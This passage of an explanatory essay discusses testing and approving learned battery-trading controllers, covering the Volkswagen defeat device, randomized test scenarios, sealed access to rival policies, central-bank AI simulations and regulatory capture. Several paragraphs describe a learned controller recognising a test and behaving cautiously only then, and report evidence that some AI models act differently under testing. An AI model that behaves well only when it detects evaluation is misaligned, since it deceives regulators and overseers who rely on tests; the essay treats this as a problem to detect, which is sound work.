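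A system can also behave differently because it detects a test, as some Volkswagen diesel cars did. According to the US Department of Justice, people at the company realised that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. Volkswagen engineers then designed software to recognise the standard US emissions test, in which a car drives on rollers in a laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

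The problem came to light after an independent analysis by researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. The California Air Resources Board credits them in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen accepted the prosecutors' statement of facts as accurate in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. According to the department, the company was convicted of three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents.

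Regulators responded by making the tests less predictable. On 25 September 2015, a week after it formally accused Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) wrote to tell manufacturers to expect extra tests, which could use any driving pattern and conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use. The letter cited an existing regulation, so the EPA already had the power to depart from the published test. CARB (2015) then ran what it called "non-traditional defeat device screening cycles" on two models with 3.0-litre diesel engines and found the same type of problem that Volkswagen had already admitted in its 2.0-litre engines.

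Volkswagen's engineers intended to deceive, but a learned controller could acquire similar behaviour by accident. Suppose the battery company trains its controller partly in the official simulator, where overloads reduce the reward, and partly on market records, where they don't. If simulated prices are always whole dollars and recorded prices include cents, the controller may learn to be cautious only when prices are whole dollars, and prosecutors would find no instruction to cheat.

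Central banks have a similar worry. In her speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing and in real life. Someone testing a battery controller could check for this by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as adding cents to the simulated prices or starting each simulated day at 2 p.m. If overloads become much more common, the controller has probably learned to recognise the test.

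### Secret scenarios and the right to object

The regulator can have its own engineers write a set of test scenarios and keep it secret from applicants. This works well for dangers that a random draw would seldom include. But the set loses value with use, because each applicant that fails learns something about it, and a supplier that serves several applicants can combine what they learn.

A test stays useful longer if its scenarios are drawn at random. The regulator publishes the factors, their ranges and probabilities, and the program that generates scenarios, but draws the test scenarios only after the applicant has submitted its final policy file. The engineers may tune the controller to the whole published distribution, which is harmless because the test is meant to measure performance over that distribution. The controller with nine exceptions would have about a 95 percent chance of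 failing in at least one of 100 newly drawn environments.

Companies can't easily contest secret tests. A refused applicant may suspect that the scenario was impossible, that the simulator had a fault or that an official chose the scenarios to keep it out. But the scenarios need to be secret only until the test is over, and the regulator can then release them with the seeds, results and simulator version. If the controller failed with demand at 120 percent and four lines out, the company could point out that the operator always disconnects customers in that situation, and the regulator would have to discard the result.

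Disclosure costs little when a program can generate new scenarios, but a hand-written scenario is no longer secret once the regulator has released it.

The regulator can also prove that it did not hand-pick the random scenarios. Before the applicant submits its controller, the regulator chooses a long random seed and publishes a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that doesn't reveal the seed but lets anyone check it later. The applicant submits its own random number with the controller. The generator combines the two numbers, so neither side can control which scenarios it produces. After the test, the regulator releases its seed, and the applicant can regenerate every scenario.

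A random draw can't include anything outside the published distribution, so the tester still needs a power like the EPA's to add scenarios. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) describes how assessors in driving approvals can already look beyond the approved conditions.

### Testing against rivals' secret policies

Unlike the EPA when it tested cars, a battery regulator needs the policies of the applicant's five rivals to run a realistic test. Those policies are trade secrets, and competition law in many countries restricts competitors from exchanging plans for future prices or output. A policy file reveals more than a price list, because anyone who can run it can find out what its owner would do at any price.

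Under sealed access, companies give their models to a trusted body, which runs them together without showing them to the other companies. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) already does this for the physical side of the problem. It assesses new power plants and batteries with a detailed model of the grid in four states. That model includes confidential models of other companies' equipment. Applicants used to tune their equipment against a much simpler model that connected their plant to an idealised grid.

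AEMO launched its Connections Simulation Tool in November 2022 (AEMO, 2023). An applicant uploads a model of its plant, and the tool connects it to the full grid model on AEMO's computers. The first user, an engineering team from a battery manufacturer, ran about 15 studies in five weeks to see how the battery responded to several types of fault. The team said these studies would have been impossible without the full model, but complained of a slow connection. According to AEMO's *Connections Simulation Tool FAQs*, the tool has a standard list of faults, users can request others, and AEMO regularly updates the model with newly committed plants. Applicants don't have to use the tool, and AEMO still makes its own formal assessment.

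The models in this tool describe how equipment responds electrically to a fault, not how its owner trades. A trading policy could be added as another sealed component, but AEMO would have to replace it whenever the owner retrained it.

Secrecy also makes failures hard to explain. Users of the tool see only their own plant and the point where it joins the grid, and they most often asked to see more of the surrounding network. In a similar test, the battery applicant would learn that a line had overloaded at six o'clock but not why. As a compromise, the operator could disclose the rivals' total output. If the total were 60 megawatts, the applicant could tell that three of the 20-megawatt batteries were selling, but not which three.

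In *Proposed rule change* (2025), the Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA) and the consultancy DIgSILENT Pacific ask for grid-modelling data to be open by default. Data would be exempt if releasing it would probably make the market materially less efficient, significantly increase the risk of an attack on the grid, or reveal sensitive personal or financial information. Until AEMO had reviewed the details, registered market participants could use encrypted or compiled plant models, and only AEMO would have the source code. Encryption would not be enough to protect a trading policy, because a rival that can run the encrypted file can still learn how the policy responds.

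Testing through an interface has the same weakness. Each rival keeps its policy on its own computer, receives observations from the simulator and sends back an action. Suppose a rival moves its sales to nine o'clock when the price at six falls below a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 dollars. An applicant could find the threshold to within a dollar in seven queries by halving the range each time. The operator should therefore send the queries itself and keep the answers confidential.

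A rival could also connect the interface to a gentler policy than the one its battery uses. With a sealed file, the operator can compare the file's digital fingerprint with that of the installed software. An interface is also slow. A test of 15,000 simulated days, with a decision every five minutes, needs 4.32 million answers from each rival. If each answer takes a tenth of a second and the simulator requests them one after another, the test takes five days.

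The third option is to fit substitute policies to market data and use them as the background population. This needs no secret files, and applicants can run the substitutes in their own offices. But two models can match the records perfectly and still respond differently to a newcomer, as the earlier example of rivals that react only below 130 dollars shows. Average accuracy can also mislead. A substitute that matches 98 percent of a rival's decisions is wrong about six times a day, for a total of about half an hour, and those errors could all come when the line is fullest.

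The options work better together. Companies could develop their controllers against substitutes, and the operator could test the finished versions against the sealed policies. The operator could also check the substitutes against the sealed policies in situations that haven't yet occurred on the market. But a joint-learning test would also require each company's training software, which companies may guard even more closely.

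Even the operator's feedback could weaken competition. If the operator told all six companies that overloads disappear when three batteries sell at six o'clock and three at nine o'clock, it would in effect give them a plan for dividing the market. The operator should report the overloads to each company separately and avoid recommending who sells when.

### What central banks are simulating

Central banks have started to simulate markets in which AI systems interact, to understand the risks rather than to approve individual products. The Bank of England told Parliament in April that it was using scenario analysis and simulations, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). It rejected a committee's criticism that its approach to AI was "wait-and-see".

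The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others are language models. The partners want to compare how the two kinds allocate money and find what conditions make their decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in June 2026. Breeden said it could also explore safeguards, such as adding public policy goals to the agents' objectives or halting trading across the market if faulty models cause a collapse.

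*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a related study by four researchers, including one from the Bundesbank and one from the European Central Bank, who wrote in their own names. They simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. Withdrawing gives a small, certain return, whereas staying can pay nothing if the fund fails. A weak fund always fails, and a strong one can survive even if everybody withdraws. For funds in between, an investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

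The researchers tested two kinds of investor. One kind used Q-learning, the method in the earlier pricing experiments, and these investors all withdrew even when the fund was strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a bad experience stops a learner from trying something again. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that withdrawing always pays 1 and the investor estimates that staying pays 1.1. If the fund fails once and pays 0, a learning rate of 0.5 lowers that estimate to 0.55. The investor then usually withdraws, so it rarely gets the good results that would correct its estimate.

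Language models never withdrew from a strong fund. But in the intermediate range, identical models with the same instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and their decisions were hard to predict. When the researchers gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund's condition, the models' beliefs became more alike and they tended to make the same choice. The same information had no effect on the Q-learning investors.

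The study used a simple game and investors that the researchers built, so it can't predict a run on a real fund. But it shows that a test can give opposite results depending on the type of software the co-players use. A battery regulator could require every company to disclose its learning method, such as Q-learning or a language model, which reveals much less than the policy itself. The tester could then at least choose stand-ins of the right type.

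### Regulatory capture and small companies

Economists call it "regulatory capture" when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. In a white paper, Gilbert and colleagues describe a technical route to it. Designers decide which information a learning system observes. The paper's example is Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone for its Autopilot software, without documenting how this changed the cars' behaviour. Once a learning system dominates its field, its sensors can become the main way everyone else observes the field too. Independent agencies then lose authority and may even redesign the field to fit the system.

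The battery regulator could have this problem if it adopted the applicant's simulator as the official one. Suppose the simulator records power flows only as five-minute averages. Every later applicant would train in it, and the grid operator would have little reason to install meters that measure shorter peaks, because no controller or test would use their readings. Overloads lasting 30 seconds would still damage the line but would not appear in the records. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to document where their data come from and how the data fit the field's norms. The regulator should also decide for itself what to measure before any company offers it a simulator.

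Those who propose an alternative can have interests too. AEMO's *Modelling requirements* names PSS/E and PSCAD as the programs it uses for connection studies. DIgSILENT Pacific, which co-wrote the Australian proposal, belongs to a group that develops a different program, PowerFactory. The proposal would require AEMO to release data in vendor-neutral formats, which would make it easier for PowerFactory to compete. The requirement may still be good policy, since it would also help universities and small consultancies.

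Prescribed tests can favour large companies because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. In the earlier invented figures, a retest costs 50,000 dollars and happens every four and a half months, which comes to about 133,000 dollars a year. A company with one battery that earns 2,400 dollars an evening would spend about 15 percent of its sales on retests. A company with ten such batteries that use the same controller and can be tested together would spend 1.5 percent. Large companies can also afford to send engineers to the committees that write the tests.

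If designers run the tests, small companies would each have to build or buy a simulator. AEMO supplies users of its tool with computing power and software licences, but take-up was slow at first. Before the launch, AEMO received 54 positive responses to its call for interest. By mid-2023, 14 organisations had signed the access agreement and two had run studies. Rising project costs had led some potential users to cut optional spending such as the tool's fees, and legal review at some organisations took so long that projects had passed the stage where the tool would have helped.

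ARENA proposes that AEMO stop charging for modelling data and recover the expense as part of its ordinary costs. A battery regulator could pay for a first approval test in the same way, so that a new company would not face the whole bill before it had sold any electricity. The regulator would probably have to charge for retests, because otherwise a company could keep submitting controllers until one passed by luck.
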